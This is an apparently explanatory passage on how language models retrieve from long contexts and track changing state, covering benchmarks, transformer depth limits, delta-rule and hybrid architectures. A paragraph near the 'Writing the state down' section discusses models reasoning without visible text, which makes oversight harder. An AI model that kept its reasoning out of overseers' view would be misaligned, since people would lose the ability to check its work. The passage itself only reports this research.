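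In this case the earlier text did affect the outcome. The record of failed attempts seems to have made the model less likely to try again, even though another attempt might have worked. A model can therefore fail because it uses its context, and a longer memory would make that kind of failure worse.

Searching a long text involves several difficulties at once. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by the search-database company Chroma, isolated the effect of length by having models copy a long row of one repeated word with a single odd word in it. All the models tested got worse as the row grew, even though the task is equally simple at every length. The report covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and newer ones may do better.

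### Reading a score

A model can answer a question about a long document correctly without using much of it. In *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model searches a long text by keyword, skims it, and reads selected parts closely. It keeps short notes, each with a pointer to the passage that supports it, and writes the final answer from the notes alone. On two sets of demanding questions about novels, code, legal documents and other long texts, the system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched strong models that read everything. It used as little as an eighth of the tokens, and its accuracy barely changed as texts grew to two million tokens.

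A model can therefore score well on such questions while using only a small part of the text. This is true even of a model that reads the whole text, because its answer doesn't show which parts affected it.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret because it can have several causes. *VELD-QA* (2026) separates some of them with questions about long documents full of charts and tables. It compares models' scores when they receive only the right pages with their scores when they receive the top three pages from a search. When the search had found every page that mattered, the other material lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models by only 1.9 to 4.2 points. When it had missed one, they lost 35 to 39 points. Most of the loss for these newer models came from evidence missing from the search results.

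By contrast, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9, even with every relevant page and at most a couple of extra ones in front of them. In 87% of those errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A test that checked only whether the model had found the right page would have counted these answers as correct.

The key story has the same limits as a test. If a model answers "drawer" when the story puts the key in a drawer, and "coat pocket" when the story puts it there, the model has kept, found and used one sentence. It could do this without using the rest of the story, including the dinner party. "How many times did someone move the key?" is a stricter question, because one more sentence anywhere in the story could change the answer. It is also easier to guess, since the number is probably small, so a fair test would need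 several versions of the story with the key moving once, four times and not at all.

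## Keeping track of facts that change

To count how many times a key moves in a story, a model has to use every move, and it may have to do the same to say where the key is now. Suppose a man puts the key in a drawer, and several paragraphs later a woman swaps the contents of the drawer and a blue box. The key is now in the box, but the last sentence that mentions it places it in the drawer. A model that correctly retrieves this sentence and repeats the location gives the wrong answer.

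State tracking means maintaining the current value of something as successive inputs change it. The original story doesn't require state tracking, because one sentence gives the answer and nothing later changes it.

### Updates that build on one another

Replace the drawer with a cabinet of five drawers, numbered 0 to 4 from the top, and put the key in drawer 0. The brother moves it down by 2 drawers, then by 1, 0, 3 and 4, and whenever he passes the bottom drawer he carries on from the top. If s(t) is the drawer after move t, and x(t) is the size of that move, then

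s(t) = (s(t−1) + x(t)) mod 5

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5.

| Move | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer afterwards | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The key ends up in drawer 0. Working that out from the last move requires knowing the drawer before it, which depends on the drawer before that, and so on back to the start. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to test tracking because the answer can't be looked up.

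*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four grades by how each new value depends on old ones. The grades come from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any system with finitely many states can be broken down into a few basic kinds of component.

| Kind of update | In a program | In the story | What the answer depends on |
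|---|---|---|---|
| None after the first | x = 4 | The key is in the box and stays there | One sentence |
| Replacement | x = 4, later x = 2 | The brother moves the key to the drawer | The latest sentence about the key |
| Change relative to the old value | x = x + 3 | He moves the key three drawers down | Every move since a sentence last named a drawer |
| Exchange with another value | (x, y) = (y, x) | She swaps the contents of the box and the drawer | Every relevant swap, in order |

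Order matters in the last grade, unlike in sums. If the key starts in the box, swapping the contents of the box and drawer, then those of the drawer and basket, leaves it in the basket, while doing the swaps in the opposite order leaves it in the drawer.

The harder grades of state tracking also occur outside puzzles. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of chess moves written as pairs of squares. "From a8 to a7" doesn't name a piece, so a reader has to know what stood on a8. They prove that following a board from such moves is as hard as following arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measured ordinary Python functions by counting the steps at which a changed value could alter the final output. Many functions scored very low and many others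 very high. How often ordinary prose needs the harder grades is an open question.

### Each update needs a deeper layer

A recurrent network computes its state s(t) from s(t−1) at every token, using the same part of the network each time. Mozer and colleagues argue that a transformer can't do this for long, because information moves only upwards through its layers. Suppose that at the first move, layer 3 works out that the key is in drawer 2. The token for the second move can't use that result to compute the new location until layer 4, and the token for the third move can't use the new location until layer 5. If each move takes one layer, a 32-layer model that works this way has no layers left after the thirtieth move.

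Long before that, the location becomes hard to use, because the lower layers at later tokens don't have access to it. In the story about Fred and his fishing pole, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash took "bank" first as a river bank and then as a money bank. In Mozer and colleagues' diagram, the model settles on the river meaning in the sixth layer. The word is therefore still ambiguous in the first five layers at every later token, and the common association between banks and cash machines can determine the answer.

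The model sometimes answered correctly even in 2025, newer models make the mistake much less often, and the example involves only one inference. The example is evidence that a transformer can have trouble reaching a late result, but it doesn't show that the model ran out of layers.

A second dialogue, the guessing game, involves more updates. Gemini 3 in its "fast" mode answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model could have played well without a secret number by keeping track of the range its answers still allowed, which shrinks with every reply.

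The depth argument applies only to updates that depend on one another. If the umbrella and the key move independently, a transformer can represent their locations separately, so moving the umbrella thirty times doesn't increase the depth needed to track the key. Running the same layers several times, as some newer transformers do, adds depth but doesn't help much, because each dependent update still uses some of that depth and a long enough chain of them uses all of it.

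### Combining updates before applying them

The argument assumes that the model applies the moves one at a time, but it can combine them instead. In the cabinet example, it can first add neighbouring moves: 2 + 1 = 3 and 0 + 3 = 3, with the 4 left over. In the next round, 3 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and in the last round 1 + 4 leaves 0. Each round halves the number of items, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds. This also works for swaps, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, but the model must combine neighbours in their original order.

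Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can do this for any tracking problem with a fixed, finite set of states. Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They estimate that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for 440,000, but those figures leave out the rounding. With it, the formula guarantees 64 symbols at 32 layers and about 262,000 at 80. Either way, a deep model has enough layers for more updates than most documents contain.

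Mozer and colleagues object that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. But Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, requiring them to name the current arrangement at every token. The longest sequence a model could handle with at least 95% accuracy grew exponentially with depth. On their fitted curve, 6 layers handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theory. Widening the layers helped far less, since doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

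Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then examined their internal activity to see which method they had learned. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and restored the original internal activity for the first t tokens at one layer, to see whether the original answer came back. The stretch of early tokens that no longer mattered grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the models combine rearrangements in groups that double in size. If the models applied the rearrangements one by one, that stretch would grow at a steady rate from layer to layer.

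Some models first took a shortcut. Any rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a transformer can work out which in a few layers by counting. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the model then finds the right one among the rest by combining groups. Whether a model learned the shortcut depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes just on the order of the training examples. Models without the shortcut generally did better on longer sequences.

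Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. A layer partway up such a transformer holds something like the combined effect of the last eight moves, not a location. The location appears only once the combined moves reach back to the start. A model can therefore give the right answer about a changing world without tracking its state at each step, which the strong reading of the claim requires.

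The method's accuracy was perfect up to roughly the training length and then dropped steeply. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same method on situations described in ordinary language. Their models, like Merrill and Sabharwal's, received the correct state at every token during training, which a story doesn't provide.

### Tracking something the text doesn't state

A transformer can also learn to track without such labels. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol from artificial sources with hidden states. The best possible predictor of such a source keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and revises it after every symbol:

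new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × P(symbol, then state j | state i), summing over all i

One of their illustrations is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "0 1" knows that the random digit comes next. If the reader sees "1 0" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the reader's beliefs about the digit after that differ. It is certainly 0 after "0 1", but has a three in four chance of being 1 after "1 0".

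A model that kept only what it needed for its next prediction could treat the two cases alike. Shai and colleagues tested for this with a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the ideal belief states. Distances between the recovered points closely followed distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31), so the transformer had kept distinctions that would matter only later. The structure disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so it wasn't an artifact of the fitting.

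The sources had only a few hidden states, and the researchers read the beliefs but did not test whether altering them changed the predictions. Still, this is good evidence that next-symbol training can produce a running estimate of an unseen situation, even in a network without recurrence.

### A recurrent state that can't swap

Merrill and colleagues prove that the state-space models S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit, even though they have a recurrent state. With a fixed number of layers, both kinds of model can solve only problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation can solve, however long the input. Under a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, this rules out keeping track of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. In their everyday example, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then trade coins in pairs.

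The cause is the state update that makes these models fast to train. Within a layer, Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number. This can make the entry for the box or the drawer fade, but it can't move the content of one into the other, as a swap requires. An LSTM can do this because each of its updates mixes the whole hidden state and passes it through a nonlinear function.

Merrill and colleagues compared the two kinds of recurrence on three tasks with 60 possible states each. One was addition modulo 60, and in the other two the order of the updates mattered. A simple recurrent network with one layer learned all three at every length. On the two tasks where order mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and transformers often needed more layers than the other two and never fewer. They then modified S4 so that each token supplied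 a full matrix for updating the state. One layer of this model also learned all three tasks. Its update is still linear, so a computer can combine neighbouring tokens in pairs during training.

The delta rule, which linear-attention models use to correct the value stored under a key vector, allows a cheaper fix. With β between 0 and 1, it can erase and replace. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that letting β rise to 2 makes much harder tracking possible. To see why, take β = 2, the key vector (1, −1)/√2 and a new value of zero. The update then multiplies the stored matrix by

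I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges the values stored under (1, 0) and (0, 1). If these are the key vectors for the door key and the umbrella, the two objects have traded places in a single step.

### How many examples a network needs

A network that can track state in principle may still need far too many examples to learn to do it. Ebrahimi and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured this in over 200,000 training runs. They gave networks sums like the one about the cabinet, with different moduli and lengths, and searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. They compared a 6-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM, and a one-layer recurrent network in which each input selects a full matrix that multiplies the state.

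The networks learned from three formats. For the input 2 1 0 3 4, the first gives only the final total modulo 5, which is 0. In the second, the network reads all five numbers and then writes out the running totals, 2 3 3 1 0, which is a simple chain of thought. In the third, the network gives the running total as soon as it reads each number. The table shows how many examples the transformer and the LSTM needed for sums modulo 5, with sequences of mixed lengths up to the stated maximum.

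| What the network learns from | Transformer, up to 5 numbers | Transformer, up to 20 | LSTM, up to 5 numbers | LSTM, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final total only | 2,600 | not learned | 387 | not learned |
| Running totals after the whole input | 148 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 68,100 |
| Running totals alongside the input | 671 | 2,000,000 | 153 | 80 |

When the running totals were provided with the input, the LSTM needed fewer examples for longer sequences, because each extra number gave it more training on the same update. The transformer needed about 3,000 times as many examples as the LSTM. When only the final total was provided, both failed at 20 numbers, but the third network learned sums of up to 30 numbers from 1,100 examples. Training it on short sequences first reduced that to 163 examples.

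In the middle row, the LSTM needed 40 times as many examples as the transformer, and the recurrent network with full matrices didn't learn sums of up to 20 numbers at all. After reading the whole input, a recurrent network has to reproduce its working from the beginning, so it must have stored every number, not just the current total. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited recall of a fixed-size state. But twenty numbers from 0 to 4 take only about 46 bits, and the LSTM had 768 units, so the difficulty is probably in learning to store the list rather than in having room for it.

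The networks also differed in how much training at one length helped at others. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues added up the examples needed to learn each length separately and divided by the number needed to learn all of them together. A ratio well above 1 means that training at one length helps at others. The ratio was well above 1 for the recurrent networks, except when they wrote the totals after the input, and around 1 or below for the transformer. With chain of thought, the transformer's ratio was 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took over three times as many examples as learning each in a separate model. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the transformer was close to chance in every format, while the LSTM that gave totals alongside the input was perfect for every modulus up to 20.

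The conference summary of *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* compares the recurrent solution to a proof by induction, because the network learns one step and repeats it. A transformer that combines moves in groups has to learn a different grouping for each length, which fits the results of Li and colleagues. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why large models get worse as their context fills up. That is a large extrapolation from small networks adding numbers, and they acknowledge that more realistic tasks may behave differently.

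### Tens of thousands of updates

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests all four grades with 8 to 64,000 updates. The four versions of each problem come from the same source sequence, so they have the same variables and number of updates and differ only in the kind of update.

In one experiment, researchers trained models of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of up to 256 updates. Transformers learned replacement at those lengths, but even the better of two versions began to fail at about ten times the training length. They didn't fully learn exchanges even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, was perfect on the first three grades up to 64,000 updates. With β allowed to reach 2, it handled exchanges up to roughly ten times the training length.

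One of these results contradicted earlier theory, which held that the delta rule with β no greater than 1 couldn't track whether a count is odd or even. The researchers found that it can, by using the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

Models trained on ordinary text did much worse. Two 7-billion-parameter models, a transformer and a hybrid, got about 90% right on replacement, but every text-trained model in this part of the study was at chance on exchanges at all lengths. Small models that were almost perfect on one phrasing of a simple task were near chance when the same sequence was reworded to describe spreadsheet cells.

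The study also tested four recent commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well on fixed values and replacement, but on relative changes and exchanges they fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The study didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which is stronger than Sol and Luna. A model that can run code could also solve any of these problems with a few lines of Python. The difference between the grades matters more than the exact lengths. These models can report the latest location of a key that has been moved many times if the text names each new place, but over a long text they can't keep track of the key if its new location has to be worked out.

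### Writing the state down

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing its intermediate results as text. If it writes the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, each new total depends only on the last one and the next move, so computing it takes the same few layers whether the cabinet story has five moves or five thousand. A result that was available only in a high layer also becomes a token that the lowest layer can read at the next step. The written text does the job of the recurrent connection that the transformer lacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer needed a thousand times fewer examples when it could use text this way.

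Writing out intermediate steps takes more time and memory as the number of updates grows. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length, so a few remarks at the end of a long text aren't enough, and the obvious method writes at least one token per update. The model generates these tokens one after another, and each takes up space in the context window and the cache. In the 32-layer transformer whose cache takes 131 KB per token, 10,000 written totals add about 1.3 GB at one token each. Jain and Velingker's models ran out of tokens this way while checking a long list.

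Mistakes accumulate as well. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error. In a running sum, one wrong total makes all the later ones wrong unless a second mistake cancels it. A model may also fail to use a state it has written down. Gemini 3, for example, wrote down the number 42 and then rejected the guess "42".

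Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as a "cop out" for the kind of tracking that people do without noticing. Someone reading a novel, for example, doesn't have to keep repeating how two characters are related. They would prefer recurrent connections that carry the state forward inside the network, although this would mean giving up the parallel training that made transformers practical.

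Notes and summaries apply the same idea to long sessions. A system that periodically replaces its history with a summary computes

new summary = f(old summary, latest stretch of text)

which is a recurrent network whose state consists of words. It has the same strengths and weaknesses. A summary that reads "the key is now in the box" saves the model from working through the swaps again, and removes the outdated sentence about the drawer. But whoever writes the summary has to decide what to keep before anyone asks a question. If the summary mentions only that the family tidied the study, the key's location is gone. Keeping the original text and adding a pointer from each note to its source avoids the loss, as in the SCOUT system, but then the store grows with the text.

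Models need this kind of tracking in conversations whenever a user adds to a request or revises it. Suppose someone planning a trip sets a budget of £500, changes it to £400 and then asks to take 10% off. The right figure, £360, appears nowhere in the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 language models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Models that scored above 90% with complete instructions had average drops of 30–40% when the same requirements arrived gradually. The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 fell about as much as those of far smaller models.

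Putting all the pieces into a single message didn't cause a comparable drop, so splitting the instructions hadn't lost any information. Performance fell because the model received them over several turns, with its own replies in between. Models that reasoned at length before answering had the same problem, so extra written reasoning alone didn't fix it. Mozer and colleagues cite the result as a failure of state tracking, but other explanations would fit. For example, a model that guesses the missing requirements early and then sticks to its first answer would show the same drop, even if it could list every instruction correctly.

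The 30–40% drop was measured on models from the first half of 2025. It is probably smaller now, because such findings tend to fade as models improve, as Queen and Zou showed, and current models are good at replacing an old value with a new one, which is all that most corrections in a conversation require. The StateBench results are more concerning for requests that build on earlier ones over a very long session, such as repeated adjustments to the same budget.

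People can check a written state, such as a running total or a note about the key, but they can't read one that exists only in a network's activations, and probes recover only the facts that someone thought to look for. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other oversight methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. The recurrent connections that Mozer and colleagues favour would save tokens but put more of the state where people can't read it.

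## Models that combine attention with a recurrent state

Hybrid models combine attention with a fixed-size recurrent state. The simplest kind cuts a long text into segments, uses ordinary attention inside each segment, and passes the state from one segment to the next. Newer hybrids alternate attention layers with recurrent layers, and both kinds of layer process every token.

### Passing a state between segments

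Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, replaced the written summary with a few vectors that a transformer can learn to write and read during training. They placed one copy of these vectors, called memory tokens, before each segment's text and another after it. A token can attend only to what comes before it, so the text can read the first copy, and the second copy can collect information from the text. The second copy's output from the last layer becomes the memory for the next segment.

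Suppose the sentence about the drawer is in the second segment of the key story and the question is in the fifth. Attention in the fifth segment can't reach the drawer sentence, so the memory vectors that leave the second segment have to contain the key's location, and those that leave the third and fourth have to still contain it.

These vectors pass from the top layer of one segment to the bottom layer of the next, so the lowest layers can use what the highest layers computed earlier. Mozer and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers lack this kind of connection. Here the connection operates only once per segment, so if the key moves several times within a segment, one stack of layers still has to track every move.

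Bulatov and colleagues let gradients flow back through up to four earlier segments, whereas Transformer-XL stores activations from earlier text but passes no gradients back through them. On a copying task of 360 tokens, their model still copied perfectly when the sequence was split into nine segments, while Transformer-XL fell to the level of a transformer with no memory. In one test, their model compressed 12 tokens into 6 vectors and then reproduced them, so a vector could hold more than one token.

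Results on ordinary text were less clear. With segments of 50 tokens, ten memory vectors lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 39.05 to 26.37. Transformer-XL reached a similar 26.54 but stored 800 vectors, the activations of 50 tokens in each of its 16 layers. Increasing the number of memory vectors from 5 to 50 helped little. With segments of 150 tokens, adding memory vectors to a Transformer-XL with a full-sized store improved its perplexity only from 24.12 to 23.99.

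### Names that outlasted the attention window

Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, examined which words a carried state helps to predict. They gave one layer of a 12-layer transformer a state of 512 vectors. The model reads text in blocks of 512 tokens, and each token attends both to nearby text and to the state. At the end of a block, the state vectors attend to the block and to one another, and the model mixes the result, z, into the old state, c:

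new c = g ⊙ c + (1 − g) ⊙ z

The gate g works like an LSTM's forget gate, but the model applies it once per block instead of once per token, or about 117 times over 60,000 tokens. A gate of 0.99 leaves 31% of a stored value after 117 updates and almost nothing after 60,000.

In the version that did best overall, g doesn't depend on the text, so the state is a moving average of what the vectors have collected. A full LSTM-style gate, which can vary what it keeps from each block, usually did slightly worse. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that the state was used for little complex reasoning.

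The recurrent model had about 3% lower perplexity on books, and 12–13% lower on mathematics papers and computer code, than a 13-layer transformer that takes the same amount of computation. To see where the gain on books came from, Hutchins and colleagues picked five books at random and compared the model's predictions with Transformer-XL's. For each book, they looked at the four tokens whose prediction improved the most.

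Of these 20 tokens, 17 belonged to proper names, two to chapter titles listed earlier in a table of contents, and one to a Dutch word that recurs in one of the books. In 19 cases, the word did not appear in the attention window, so the model must have used its state. In a memoir about Marie Antoinette, the model gave the rest of the name "Gomin" a probability of 69% after the first letter, while Transformer-XL gave it about 3 in a million.

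Choosing the largest improvements exaggerates the benefit for a typical word. But the same pattern held among the 40 most improved tokens in each book, and it did not appear among the tokens that Transformer-XL predicted better.

A second experiment tested the state more directly by running the same trained model twice, once normally and once with the state cleared every 4,096 tokens. Clearing the state removed the model's advantage on words it had last seen before the current segment, which were again mostly names and chapter titles. The book *Baby Mine* gives its title at the beginning and again in a closing notice about 71,000 tokens later. The model gave "Baby" in that notice a probability of 9% with the state intact and about 3 in a million with it cleared.

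The LSTMs of 2018 kept little more than the rough topic of distant text. This state is much larger and is updated far fewer times. The names it kept were also often those of main characters, which recur throughout a book, so the model had many chances to learn to store them. A detail that matters only once, such as the location of a key, is probably harder to keep.

Hutchins and colleagues also report that a model can learn during training to ignore its state completely, and that it doesn't recover once this happens. They avoided this by choosing initial values that made the gates tend to preserve the state. Doubling the state to 1,024 vectors improved perplexity slightly, but doubling it again made perplexity worse. Letting every layer read the state, not just the recurrent one, usually improved predictions but made each training step take 35–40% longer.

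### Kimi Delta Attention

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot AI (2025) describe a hybrid model that doesn't need segments. It repeats a group of four layers, three with a fixed-size recurrent state and one with ordinary attention.

The recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that builds on the delta rule, which corrects the value already stored under a key vector. The delta rule can remove an old fact only when a new token arrives with a similar key vector. If the umbrella drops out of the story for good, nothing overwrites its location, which stays in the matrix and interferes with other look-ups. Gated DeltaNet deals with this by shrinking the whole matrix by a factor that it computes for each token. Kimi Delta Attention computes a separate factor for each entry of the key vector:

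S′(t) = S(t−1) A(t)

S(t) = S′(t) + β [v(t) − S′(t) k(t)] k(t)ᵀ

A(t) is a diagonal matrix of the factors, each between 0 and 1. The second line applies the ordinary delta rule to the state matrix after it has decayed.

Suppose the key vector is (1, 0) for the door key and (0, 1) for the umbrella, and both objects are in the blue box, which has the value 1. The matrix is [1 1]. To forget the umbrella, Gated DeltaNet must multiply both entries by the same factor, so a factor of 0.1 leaves [0.1 0.1]. Kimi Delta Attention can use separate factors of 1 and 0.1, which leaves [1 0.1] and preserves the door key's location.

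In a trained model, key vectors have many more entries and no entry belongs to just one object, so the separation is never this clean. *Linear Attention Architectures* points out that the correction in the second line still has only one strength, β, for the whole vector.

Finer control also gives the network more to learn, which helps explain why Kimi Delta Attention did badly in Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying test. Moonshot's own tests gave the opposite ranking, with Kimi Delta Attention more accurate than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 at reversing a random sequence, looking up paired items and tracking 64 separate stacks, at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens. The two groups used different training set-ups, which seem to matter as much as the update rule.

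### Why some attention layers remain

According to *Kimi Linear*, retrieval from long texts is still the main weakness of models that use only linear attention. The team therefore kept some ordinary attention. To find the best ratio of the two, they trained models of the same size with the same amount of computation and measured perplexity on text unlike the training data.

| Recurrent layers for each attention layer | Perplexity |
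|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The best and worst perplexities differ by only 3%. One recurrent layer per attention layer did about as well as three, and Moonshot chose three because that ratio needs less computation and a smaller cache. These results can't establish how few attention layers are enough for exact recall, because a few failed look-ups barely change perplexity.

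The attention-only model performed worse than most of the hybrids, so the recurrent layers do more than save memory. For example, they provide information about word order, because a recurrent state depends on the order in which tokens arrive. The attention layers in Moonshot's final design therefore need no position information of their own.

### The matched comparison

Moonshot then trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used attention in every layer. The other two were hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and one with Kimi Delta Attention in three out of four layers. Each model had 48 billion parameters and used about 3 billion of them for any one token. The table shows their scores on a few tests. The first two tests use short texts, and the others use texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

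| Test | Attention only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Reproducing one of several similar replies | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Questions about long documents (LongBench v2) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

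The hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention matched or beat the attention-only model on most tests, although only a quarter of its layers keep a cache that grows with the context. Its cache was up to 75% smaller, and with a million tokens of context it generated text up to six times as fast.

Moonshot's full design averaged 2.3 points higher than the attention-only model on the long-context tests, though it was slightly behind on three of the eight scores. Adding recurrent layers wasn't enough to produce this lead, since two other hybrids averaged lower than the attention-only model. One was the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The other was a version of the Kimi Delta Attention hybrid that, unlike the full design, added position information to its attention layers. It averaged 51.8, slightly below the attention-only model. Because the full design's lead is small and was measured by its own developers, it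 is better evidence that a hybrid can save memory without losing accuracy than that hybrids are more accurate.

### Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and the closed models

In July 2026, Moonshot AI used the same design for a much larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens. Its model card, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of ordinary attention. Every fourth layer and the last one use ordinary attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

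The blogger codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the recurrent state in each head is a 128 by 128 matrix. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, the full state has about 109 million numbers, or 217 MB at 16 bits each. This is over 3,000 times the size of the larger LSTM state that Rae and Razavi listed.

K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers but changes its 24 attention layers. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that each attention layer in K3 attends to all the preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, a learned index first selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, about 0.2% of a million-token text. Positions that the index doesn't select remain available for later queries, so the change mainly saves computation. However, if the index misses a relevant sentence, that sentence can't influence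 the layer's output at that point.

A recurrent state makes it harder to reuse computation across requests that start with the same long text. With attention, a server can store the cache for that text and reuse it, or cut it back to an earlier token, because every token has its own entries. A recurrent state has no separate entries to remove, so the server must save a copy of the state at each point where it might need to resume. Moonshot describes this as a new difficulty for reusing stored text and has published software that handles it.

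Moonshot also warns that K3 can become highly unstable if the software running it leaves out K3's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a conversation with another model. Moonshot attributes this to K3's training, in which the earlier reasoning always stayed in the context. The warning is evidence that a model can come to depend on text that stays in its context, whichever kind of layer reads it.

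Other open-weight models are hybrids too. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention. Anyone can check the design of an open-weight model by examining its files, but this isn't possible with closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Moonshot ranked above K3 overall when K3 was released. Outsiders can measure how well a closed model performs and how much text it accepts, but they can't tell from either whether it has a recurrent state. K3's lower ranking is therefore no evidence for or against hybrids, and the experiments that separate the two kinds of state require open weights.

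### Keeping one kind of state and dropping the other

A correct answer from a hybrid model doesn't show whether the information came from the attention cache or the recurrent state. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, using a method they call split-prefill. They let a model read a short context normally, saved its cache and recurrent state, then erased one of the two and gave the model a question.

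Their main tests used two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1-3B, with 3 billion, runs attention and a Mamba state side by side in every layer. An appendix adds larger models, up to the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. There were four tasks:

- give the value stored under a name in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries
- give the item at a certain position in a list of 4 to 10
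- follow an instruction to answer only in a particular language, when the question is in English
- answer a neutral question in the style of a character described earlier, such as a pirate

With both the cache and the recurrent state, the models in the table below scored 94–100% on the first three tasks and 69–99% on the fourth. Each cell gives the score with only the cache, then the score with only the recurrent state.

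| Model | Dictionary | List | Language | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 1 / 70 | 14 / 49 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 1 / 79 | 6 / 28 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 / 0 | 96 / 2 | 25 / 41 | 33 / 18 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 94 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 0 / 77 | 14 / 80 |

The two small models kept 64–98% of their full accuracy on exact retrieval with the cache alone, but got every retrieval question wrong with the recurrent state alone. They followed the language instruction 70–79% of the time with the recurrent state alone and about 1% of the time with the cache alone.

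The zeros probably occur because a hybrid's attention layers already retrieve items well, so its recurrent layers would barely lower the loss by learning to do it too. In the Block-Recurrent Transformer, where attention couldn't reach the names, the recurrent state did keep them. Lack of room can't explain the zeros, because Afendulev and colleagues got the same result with very short lists.

The division is less sharp in some larger models. With the cache alone, Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction a quarter of the time and preserved the character's style better than with the recurrent state alone. Falcon-H1-7B also did slightly better on style with the cache alone (29%) than with the recurrent state alone (25%).

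### Mixing two contexts

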